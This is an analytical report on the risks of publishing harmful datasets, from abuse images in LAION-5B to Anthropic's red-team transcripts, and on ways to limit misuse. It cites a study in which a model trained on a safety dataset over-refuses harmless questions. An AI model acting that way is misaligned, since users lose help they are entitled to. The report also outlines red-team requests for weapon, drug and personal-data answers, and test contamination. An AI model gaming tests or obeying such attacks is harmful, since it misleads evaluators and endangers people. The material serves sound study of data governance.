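LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of those links were probably dead by then. The Register's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Taints Image Generators* (2023) reports that the Stanford researchers had called their own count "a significant undercount". Both could be right, because LAION's upper bound covers only images that the child-protection organisations already knew about. The fingerprints it used also match only exact copies of a file, so they would miss a resized copy. Removing the 65 million suspicious links should have removed some of the images missed for these reasons.

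### Training harmful systems

A model trained to imitate hostile text will produce more of it. In June 2022 an independent researcher trained a model called GPT-4chan on posts from a message board with a long reputation for racism, and later deployed it. Ganguli and colleagues cite the case as evidence that one person can do this fairly easily. But the message board was public, so keeping Anthropic's transcripts private would not have stopped someone with the same idea. Researchers have also used harmful examples to weaken models' safety training. Even if they aimed to expose a weakness, Ganguli and colleagues had warned against this kind of use.

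More is known about how people later used the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Anthropic keeps in the same public repository and built partly from the same kind of attacks. Other papers have cited the study behind it more than 1,000 times. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 of these papers and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset to compare training methods or mentioned it as background.

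Ganguli and colleagues warned users of the transcripts not to assume they cover every harm. The transcripts contain no requests for malicious code, for instance. The companion dataset is also limited as a safety benchmark because it does not mark how serious each item is. A question about what somebody would write in alphabet soup counts as much as one about a violent crime.

The best-documented harm came from using the companion dataset as intended. Chehbouni and colleagues trained one model on the whole dataset and another on only the helpful part. The first refused harmless questions more often for some groups than for others, and it used the word "sorry" in 20% of its answers, compared with 0.1% for the second. A developer could release such a model believing it was safer. The researchers did not test models that other people have trained on the data, so it isn't clear how many have the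 same fault.

Nobody knows how much the abuse images in LAION-5B affected the models trained on it. According to the Stanford report, a model can combine what it has learned about sex and about children without having seen any abuse, but the images probably still have some influence. Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised LAION's improvements and called for these "tainted models" to be withdrawn. One of them, an older version of Stable Diffusion popular for making explicit images, remained easy to get until around the time LAION re-released the dataset.

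### Exposing people who appear in the data

A conversation with a machine can still contain somebody's personal details. In about 916 of Anthropic's transcripts, the attacker tried to obtain information such as addresses or identity numbers. The models invented some of the answers. Ganguli and colleagues found that one address did not exist, but they could not easily check a social security number. They therefore removed everything that matched a set of text patterns for such details, real or not. They acknowledge in their documentation that some may remain, so their answer of "No" to the question of whether the data could identify anyone is too confident.

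The crowdworkers face a smaller risk. Anthropic told them it might publish "unattributed transcripts" and replaced their names with numbers. But all of a person's transcripts carry the same number, and about 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each. Someone who recognised a colleague's style in one transcript could find hundreds more, containing remarks the colleague wrote only because the task required them.

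Photographs are a more direct intrusion. In 2024 Human Rights Watch gave LAION 399 links that it said could expose children's private information but did not lead to anything illegal. LAION could confirm this for only some of them but removed every link that matched. A family that put a child's picture on a blog would have had no reason to expect it in a training set, and removing a link from the list does not delete copies people have already downloaded.

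### Renewed injury to victims

Each time an image of sexual abuse is copied, more strangers may see the victim. Fortune (2023) reports the Stanford group's concern that LAION-5B was reinforcing the earlier abuse of real victims, some of whom appear several times in the dataset. A model is also more likely to learn a person's likeness if the same picture of them appears many times in its training data.

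The same thing has happened with data meant for moderation. Researchers use NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images, to build nudity detectors. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that the collection contains nearly 680 images known or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 show identified or known victims. The centre did not search for abuse images that were new to it, so there may be more.

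NudeNet had been available on an academic file-sharing site since June 2019. The charity found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used its images, or used a classifier trained on them. Of the 50 projects it examined, 13 had used the images. People trying to keep such pictures off the internet had therefore been sharing them, presumably without knowing it.

Neither the 680 images nor the 2,236 links measure the injury. A survivor may suffer a great deal from learning about a single copy.

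### Unlawful possession

LAION distributed a list of links rather than images, but developers who train on such a list usually download the images. The Stanford report concluded that anyone who had done so for LAION-5B, even in late 2023, possessed "thousands of illegal images".

404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how a widely used dataset harmed Mark Russo, who develops mobile apps. He uploaded it to his Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images, and Google suspended his accounts, a ban he called "devastating". He reported the dataset to a child-safety organisation, which led to its removal, but he could not get back into his accounts for months.

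Large companies can scan data before they train on it, but their reports of what they find can lack details that would help investigators. In the first half of 2025, Amazon sent the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children about 380,000 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material in its training data. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) says that Amazon removed the material before training but did not say where it came from, which could hinder the search for perpetrators and victims.

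According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, reports from Amazon's AI services rose from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000. Amazon had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, and said that this produced "a high percentage of false positives". The reports also did not include the flagged files. The total is therefore poor evidence of how much abuse material training data contains. For months, the public also misread it as a surge in AI-generated abuse images, although Amazon said none of its reports concerned such images.

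American law also deters people from checking whether a model can produce such images, because a successful test may create illegal material. Arkansas exempts this kind of testing, but Tech Policy Press notes that a state exemption does not protect testers from stricter federal law.

### Distress to annotators and readers

Somebody has to read harmful material to label it. Ganguli and colleagues asked the people who reviewed Anthropic's transcripts how the work made them feel, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for "afraid" and 1.73 for "attentive". Some reviewers said the tasks were fun.

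This is encouraging but weak evidence. The 49 responses came from 15 people, answering was optional, and anyone badly affected may have stopped working or ignored the survey. Conditions were also unusually good. Reviewers earned at least $20 an hour, could preview a transcript and skip it, and had a chat channel with the research staff, whereas someone who opens the public files gets only a warning.

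The ratings also concern text, mostly from arguments with a machine, so they provide little information about annotators who have to look at photographs of real abuse.

### Spoiled tests

A public test set can lose its value if developers train on it, even if no one is directly hurt. Suppose a classifier would get 70% of a test's 1,000 items right, but its developer has trained it on 300 of them and it has memorised the answers. It will now get all 300 right, plus 70% of the other 700, for a score of 79%. It will be no better at classifying new posts, but a platform comparing products might choose it over one that scored 75% without training on the test.

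Developers can spoil a published test without cheating. Once OpenAI had trained its classifier on sentences from HateCheck, for example, those sentences could no longer test it fairly. A web crawl can also collect a published test by accident. Outsiders often can't check whether this has happened because, as LAION points out, developers of closed models such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their training data. The harm grows slowly as more models train on the items. A publisher that leaves its dataset unchanged, as Anthropic said it would, does nothing to reverse it.

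### What does a release add?

To judge whether a release is too dangerous, one should compare the harm people could do with it to the harm they could do without it. The difference is its marginal risk. Suppose 100 people want to build a hateful chatbot, and 60 would succeed using posts already on the web. If a new dataset of insults raises that number to 62, its marginal risk is the two additional chatbots.

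By this test, most of what Anthropic released looks defensible. Racist remarks were already easy to find online in 2022, as GPT-4chan had just shown. But publishing material that is already available can still make it easier to find. Ganguli and colleagues argued that their scores and tags made the data easy to filter and navigate, which would help someone looking for the worst answers as much as someone studying them. The data was also expensive to collect, so a free copy saves money for every user, whatever their purpose.

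Small additions can also add up, even when each of ten publishers can truthfully say that its dataset adds little to the other nine.

Checking whether material is already online is a poor test of harm for images of abuse. Each new copy injures the person shown, so earlier copies don't excuse publishing another.

Technical hazards need a separate calculation, because the number of harmful items in a dataset is a poor measure of its danger. An insult can hurt whether or not it is accurate, and one more adds little to the thousands in circulation. Instructions for making a weapon work only if they are correct. A single correct recipe that people could not easily find elsewhere might add a great deal of risk, even though a hundred wrong ones may add almost none. If it allowed one person in 100 to succeed where nobody had before, that could matter far more than the two extra chatbots.

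Anthropic's transcripts include requests for instructions on making bombs and methamphetamine. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell how harmful the answers were without knowledge of weapons and chemistry, and did not know whether the crowdworkers had it. The success ratings don't help, because attackers rated whether the model had said something bad, not whether its answer was accurate. Agreement between the attacker and three reviewers on these ratings was also low, with a kappa of 0.32.

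Many of the technical answers were probably useless, since these models often made things up. But this is a guess, and in this part of the data a few items matter most. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that specialist organisations could test models in these technical fields. They could also have read the technical answers before Anthropic published them.

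## How can misuse of published material be limited, and do the limits hold?

A publisher can limit misuse by altering harmful material before release or by controlling who gets it, but both methods also limit outside review. For example, removing the hate speech from a hate-speech dataset prevents people from training an abusive chatbot on it, but also prevents critics from checking its labels.

### Omission and synthetic substitutes

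The simplest change is to leave out the worst items. For *BELLS-O*, a test of moderation systems, the team wrote 30 requests by hand in every category of harm except harm to minors, where they wrote none on ethical grounds. The 100 items in that category come from older datasets and an AI model, which supplied a larger share than usual. A child-protection worker can still dispute the label on any of them, but can't tell whether a system that detects them would also detect what real offenders write. Leaving out hand-written requests probably loses little here, since researchers would not have written like offenders either.

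Synthetic items expose no real user's words, but they contain only the kinds of harmful text that a model generates. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, examples from real traffic improved a classifier's detection of self-harm far more than synthetic examples did. Newer models write more convincing text, so the gap may have narrowed. But a critic who wants to know how people get around a rule, or which harmless posts resemble violations, still needs posts written by people.

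Synthetic material can also be dangerous. *BELLS-O* calls one of its four datasets, a set of 1,300 model-written pairs of requests and answers, the most sensitive because many of the answers are harmful.

### Redaction

Another option is to keep the item but hide part of it. Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, give advice on this for people who publish research on harmful language. They summarise it in four words:

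- **Preview:** warn readers at least a page before the first example.
- **Distance:** use few examples, and format them so that nobody mistakes them for the researchers' own views.
- **Disclaim:** put a correction next to a false claim.
- **Respect:** remove usernames and other identifying details, and avoid demeaning descriptions of the people in the data.

To create distance, researchers can replace the name of a group or a slur with a placeholder, as in "that [IDENTITY] is a [SLUR]". This works well in a paper, where an example only has to show what kind of sentence the researchers studied, but less well across a whole dataset. If a publisher changes "Northlanders are too lazy to hold down a job" to "[IDENTITY] are too lazy to hold down a job", readers can still see a derogatory generalisation but can't tell whether the policy protects the group. Placeholders would also prevent auditors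 from testing for bias by swapping one group's name for another, as auditors did with HateCheck.

Slurs cause a similar problem, because a group may have reclaimed one word and not another. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that masking harmful words to protect annotators may hinder annotation. A more specific placeholder, such as [NATIONALITY] or [RECLAIMED SLUR], would preserve more of what a critic needs, although [RECLAIMED SLUR] already includes a judgement the critic might dispute.

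"Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research" proposes a checklist, HARMCHECK, on which researchers state what they did to warn readers, protect annotators and remove personal details. The checklist doesn't restore information lost through masking, but a critic who knows that a publisher masked slurs won't mistake their absence for a gap in the data.

### Paraphrase

Removing the username from a post doesn't hide its author if anyone can find the original by searching for its text. The researchers who built a taxonomy of AI harms from 575,000 Reddit posts therefore plan to publish summaries written by a language model instead of the posts themselves.

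In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, two of the researchers checked 100 summaries and found that 93% described a harm present in the original post and 96% included the post's main harm. If the first figure holds for the whole dataset, about 40,000 summaries describe a harm that the post did not. Someone reading only the summaries can't identify these errors, because the inaccurate summaries look like the accurate ones. The summaries also leave out the sarcasm, dialect and quotation that often determine whether a post breaks a rule. They are good enough for studying which topics people complain about, but much less suitable for testing a hate-speech policy.

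Paraphrasing an item can change its label or make it more harmful. *BELLS-O* used a model to reword its synthetic items and remove stylistic habits that a moderation system might recognise. One request stated a plan to overdose, but the reworded version only implied it. A company that has a separate category for people's intent to harm themselves, as OpenAI does, might find the reworded version harder to label. The rewording also removed cautious phrases from the answers, which made some of them more harmful.

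### Labels without the content

A publisher can also release only its labels and leave readers to get the content elsewhere. *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) did this for part of a dataset of offensive jokes in English and Arabic. Of the dataset's 6,005 memes, 3,550 came from D-HUMOR, another team's dataset. D-HUMOR's makers share their images only with people who sign an access agreement, so the new dataset contains only labels and related information for those memes.

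Images are missing for 59% of all the memes, but for 96% of the English ones, so anyone who has not signed the agreement can check the labels of at most 151 of the 3,701 English memes.

Sharshar and colleagues define a harmful joke in two ways. In one passage, a joke is harmful if it uses a sensitive theme to demean or target someone. In the annotation guideline, it is harmful if it includes such a theme and could cause discomfort. A gentle joke by a wheelchair user about stairs would be safe under the first definition and might be harmful under the second. The seven annotators agreed closely on the images, with a kappa of 0.84, but readers would have to look at the memes to learn which definition they applied.

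This arrangement does have an advantage over copying the images, because D-HUMOR's makers can correct or withdraw an image without having to persuade a second publisher to do the same.

### Licences, gates and secure facilities

If altering the material would destroy its value, a publisher can try to control access. A licence sets conditions but usually lets anyone download the files. With a gated release, users have to identify themselves or accept the conditions before they can download the files. In a secure facility, which may be a room or a remote computer system, approved researchers analyse the data and take away only their results.

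The *BELLS-O* team gated all four of its datasets on Hugging Face. Gating seems reasonable for the 1,000 harmful answers, because a team member read only 200 of them and nobody checked whether the claims in them were correct.

Gated access lets the publisher know who has the data, so it can send users a correction or ask them to delete a file. It gives much less protection against someone who lies on the request form. Once users have downloaded a file, the publisher also depends on them to keep it private. Secure facilities give the publisher more control, because the data stays in the facility and the publisher can close a user's account. They also cost more to run, and researchers may not be able to use their own software there.

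Lumen, an archive long hosted at Harvard University, collects requests to remove online material and mildly restricts access to them. Google and other companies send it copies of the requests they receive. A full list of links to, say, pirated films or intimate photographs would help people find them, so Lumen's public pages generally show the website's name without the full links. A visitor who gives an email address can temporarily see a single request in full, and researchers can apply for more access.

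A reader of the public version can see that a politician has tried to remove 20 articles from a newspaper's site, but can't judge whether the request was justified without knowing which articles they were. The email step would not stop somebody determined to find one photograph, but it makes collecting thousands of links slow. It is also easier for an honest visitor than having to prove they hold a university post.

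### Researcher access under Article 40

Social media companies used to decide how much data to give researchers. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, points out that Twitter ended its free research access in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the next year. A company that can withdraw access at will can block research that embarrasses it as well as misuse.

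Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with more than 45 million users in the EU, to give researchers access to data. Under one of its two routes, researchers apply to the company for data that is already publicly accessible. Even for public data, the European Commission (2025) requires them to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only what they need.

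The route for internal data is longer:

1. The researchers consider whether public data would be enough, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* instructs them to do first. Coimisiún na Meán is the Irish regulator, which handles many requests because large platforms such as TikTok have their EU base in Ireland.
2. They apply to a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the platform is based decides whether they meet the conditions, which include belonging to a research organisation.
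3. If they do, that regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request" on their behalf, as Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains.
4. The platform provides the data. It can suggest conditions in proportion to how sensitive the data is, but under the European Commission's detailed rules, the regulator has the final say.

The regulator can go on monitoring the researchers and withdraw access at any time, according to the law firm Matheson.

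Vetted access for researchers could give critics of content policy the posts that the EU's public database of moderation decisions leaves out. A researcher could ask for a sample of removed posts and compare them with the rule they were said to break.

The research has to concern "systemic risks" to the EU. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes from a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller, describes these risks as quite broad. They include harm to fundamental rights, minors and elections. A study of whether a platform wrongly removes posts in Arabic would probably qualify, but applicants might find it harder to connect a study of whether its definition of nudity is badly worded to a systemic risk.

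Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reported on 20 May that researchers had filed almost 50 requests for internal data under Article 40 since October 2025, but none had yet obtained any. The Commission official who gave these figures said the process was improving. The day before, the Commission and national regulators had met the platforms to prepare for the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Vetted researchers had not yet had an opportunity to misuse the internal data, because none had received any.

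One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and was rejected on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later. According to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the team's own account, the application failed five of seven criteria. Among other things, the applicants had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers, shown in enough detail that they were independent of commercial interests, or demonstrated adequate data security. Two of them had earlier taken part in a pilot that discussed how to put Article 40 into practice. Either the application was careless or the requirements are hard to meet even for people who know them well, and we can't tell which from one rejection. Either way, a first-time applicant at a small institute would have reason to worry.

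Article 40 may soon matter more for AI. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT counts as a search engine because it can search the web and the act has no category for AI systems. Researchers could now try to request data on what ChatGPT refuses to answer, but OpenAI might object that the designation doesn't cover refusals unrelated to search.

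### AILuminate's hidden prompts

For a test set, the main danger is that developers will train on it, and the usual protection is to keep some items secret. MLCommons, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and universities, does this with AILuminate, a test of whether chatbots give harmful answers. The first version has 24,000 English prompts, spread equally over 12 categories of hazard. *AILuminate* (2025) describes who can see them:

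| Prompts | Number | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Public part of the practice set | 1,200 | Anyone |
| Rest of the practice set | 10,800 | On request |
| Official set | 12,000 | Confidential |

MLCommons drew the practice and official sets at random from the same pool, so neither should be harder than the other. Comparing a chatbot's scores on the two can therefore show whether its developer trained it on the practice prompts. Suppose a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to 2% of the practice prompts and 6% of the official ones, or 240 against 720. With sets of this size, chance would almost never produce such a gap. If the official prompts had leaked too, the scores would match and the training would go undetected. MLCommons therefore has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

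Hiding the prompts limits critics somewhat, but they can still challenge the rules because MLCommons publishes the definitions. Under its rule on specialised advice, for instance, an answer about medicine is acceptable if it contains a disclaimer, and annotators don't consider whether the advice is correct. A doctor can object to that rule, and a charity for former prisoners can object to the rule on hate, which allows a chatbot to demean people for their criminal history.

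The public prompts also give critics some evidence about the hidden ones. Suppose a reader finds that 60 of the 1,200 public prompts, or 5%, are unrealistic or in the wrong category. If MLCommons chose the public prompts at random, the rate among the hidden prompts is probably between about 4% and 6%. The reader can't identify the faulty hidden prompts, but can show that MLCommons should look for them. This evidence matters because MLCommons' own check on realism was fairly light. Fifteen volunteers looked at 30 to 50 prompts each, in four languages.

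Rare faults are harder to detect this way. A prompt that unfairly favours one company's chatbot might never appear in the public sample.

Secret prompts don't stay useful forever. MLCommons (2026) cites BenchRisk, an independent framework used to score 26 AI benchmarks on how long their results are likely to remain meaningful. The median score was 5 out of 100. AILuminate scored 75, but MLCommons expects it to degrade too, partly because the old prompts may be too easy to distinguish between new models. It plans to replace prompts when the data shows they no longer do so.

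Three contractors wrote most of the first prompts, and MLCommons now wants contributions from its staff, volunteers from member organisations, specialists and members of the public. That should bring in more varied language, but more people will have seen prompts that are meant to be secret. MLCommons intends to make contributors qualify first and to record who wrote each prompt, which could help trace a leak.

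### Testing without showing the prompts

A hidden prompt is no longer completely hidden after its first use, because the tester has to send it to the developer's computers. Developers can promise not to keep it, but outsiders can't easily verify whether they kept that promise.

In August 2026, Google announced a pilot that tries to replace the promise with a technical barrier. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a setup in which Google puts the model into a sealed part of a computer system, the tester adds the prompts, and the model answers there. Google can't read the prompts, and the tester can't copy the model. Cryptographic checks are supposed to prove to each side that the system is working as agreed. The partners, including MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, are testing one of Google's smaller models, a Gemini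 Flash Lite.

The sealed system is a better safeguard than a contract, but it still requires some trust because it runs in Google's own cloud and Google is the company under test. It also doesn't help the public examine the prompts, and it hides them from the developer, which might have noticed any that were badly written.

### Marker strings

Publishers who want people to read their test items can ask developers not to train on them. They commonly put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, into every file so that developers can search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it. Publishers can also test a model for the marker. If the model can complete the string from its first few characters, it probably learned the string in training.

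Neither use is reliable. If somebody copies the test items to another website without the marker string, the developer's search will miss them. A model may also have learned the string from a web page that discusses it, without having been trained on any test items. The method depends on developers looking for the string, and those who ignore it face no obvious penalty.

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a public set of tests, had accidentally got into the training data despite carrying such a marker. OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its reported results. In 2026, MLCommons wrote that even developers with policies against training on tests have difficulty keeping them out of their enormous datasets. Because training data is usually secret, outsiders can't tell how often developers miss or ignore markers.

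### Withdrawn datasets that people kept using

A publisher that discovers a serious problem after release can withdraw the data. The best evidence on what happens next comes from face recognition. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied two datasets after their creators took them down in April 2019. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained photographs of well-known people, and DukeMTMC contained camera footage from Duke University. Critics had raised concerns about how the creators collected the images and what others used them for.

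| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data after withdrawal | Still on two file-sharing and archive sites | No copy found |
| Altered versions with original images | Five still available | Two still available |
| Sampled papers from 2020 that used the data or a derivative | 54 | 73 |

The sample covered about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or something derived from it. If it was typical, roughly 270 papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M in some form and 365 used DukeMTMC. Some of the researchers had probably started work before the withdrawal. The true figures may be higher because Peng and colleagues could not find every derivative.

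DukeMTMC is the more worrying case for a publisher. Its creators seem to have removed the original successfully, but people kept using it through altered versions, such as one made up of images of each person cropped from the footage. Deleting the original file has little effect once others have built on a dataset.

Poor communication made things worse. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which gave nobody a reason to stop using a copy. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's research rules, but not through an official channel. Both official websites disappeared or became useless, so the licences were no longer available there. A publisher that withdraws a dataset would do better to leave the page up with the licence, the reason for withdrawal and a clear request to delete copies.

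Face images are useful for many commercial products, so a safety dataset, such as a collection of insults, may attract fewer users. But safety datasets are just as easy to copy and can spread in the same ways.

### Licences in practice

The licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistributing the data or anything derived from it. Peng and colleagues found 21 public code repositories offering models trained on the dataset. Only three kept the non-commercial restriction, and 18 allowed commercial use.

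Those 18 developers did not necessarily break the law, because it was unclear whether a restriction on images also applied to a model trained on them. In online discussions about a similar dataset, programmers said that people generally assumed such restrictions did not cover trained models, and that nobody could easily prove what a company had used. A company that downloads such a model may never see the original licence. Publishers can reduce this uncertainty by stating whether their conditions cover trained models, but to enforce those conditions they would still have to discover a breach and pay for a lawyer.

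For their 2026 dataset of offensive jokes, Sharshar and colleagues respected D-HUMOR's access agreement and withheld its images. But they also took 180 videos from MemeDroid, a website whose terms prohibit distribution without permission, and included samples in their dataset. They argue that this is fair use under American law because they use the videos to test AI safety and not for entertainment. A court might agree, but the case shows that a website's terms may not deter even careful researchers. A form that someone has to sign seems to work better.

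A recent medical case suggests that flagged datasets stay in use. In 2026 the data-sharing site Kaggle removed a set of face images that researchers had used to train software to recognise strokes. Many of the images showed people with Bell's palsy, a different condition, and some faces appeared to be identifiable. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that a journal retracted several papers based on flagged datasets, but at least two more papers using this one came out the same year. The researchers may have downloaded it before anyone flagged it. As with MS-Celeb-1M, users could not learn what was wrong with the data from the official reason for its removal, which in this case was copyright.

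### Who gets shut out?

Access requirements exclude some of the people a publisher most needs to hear from. A university researcher can usually show an affiliation, a secure server and a source of funding. A freelance journalist, a retired moderator or a sex worker whose account keeps disappearing may have none of these. Article 40's wait of about 80 working days is an inconvenience for a professor, but a temporary researcher's contract may end before the wait does. A secure server also takes up more of a research budget in Nairobi than in Zurich.

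Requiring independence from commercial interests can also exclude useful audits. Companies selling their own classifiers produced some of the audits that found wrong labels in public safety datasets, and others could check their claims because the data was open.

Excluding people also biases the feedback a publisher receives. Suppose 100 people would examine a dataset if it were open, but only the 60 at universities would get access if it were restricted. If the other 40 include most of the people who speak the dialect in question, the publisher will lose far more than 40% of the useful comments on that dialect.

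A publisher can reduce the damage by asking for a verified identity and a research plan without requiring an affiliation. It can also let a university or library sponsor an independent researcher, or offer free remote access to its own secure system. Outsiders could also write the analysis and have the publisher's staff run it, so that the data stays with the publisher. Publishing a random sample, as MLCommons appears to do, lets everyone check some of the material and use it to argue for access to more.

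Strict access controls make sense for material that could do lasting damage if it leaked even once, but they are hard to justify for material that anyone can find online.

| Material | Suitable protection | What critics lose | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, taxonomies and annotation guidelines | Open release, without thresholds or details of spam detection | Little | Some people will use the examples to evade the rules |
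| Ordinary insults and hate speech | Open release with warnings and without usernames | Some context | People can still find authors by searching for their words |
| Posts about health, abuse or other private matters | Public summaries, with originals in a secure facility | Exact wording, unless they get access | Independent researchers may not qualify |
| Individual annotators' labels | Random identifiers in public, demographic details behind a gate | Open checks for bias between groups of annotators | Labelling patterns may still identify someone |
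| Records of removed posts | Public records, with a sample of the posts for vetted researchers | The content, in most cases | Slow approval favours well-funded institutions |
| Test prompts | A random public sample and a hidden set that changes over time | The ability to correct individual hidden items | Outsiders have to trust whoever holds the hidden set |
| Possible instructions for weapons or drugs | Expert review, then omission or secure access | The ability to check accuracy | Few experts can do the review, and most work for governments or large institutions |
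| Images of child sexual abuse | No release; testing by organisations with lawful access, and public results for each group of victims | Any direct check of images or labels | Very few bodies can repeat the test |
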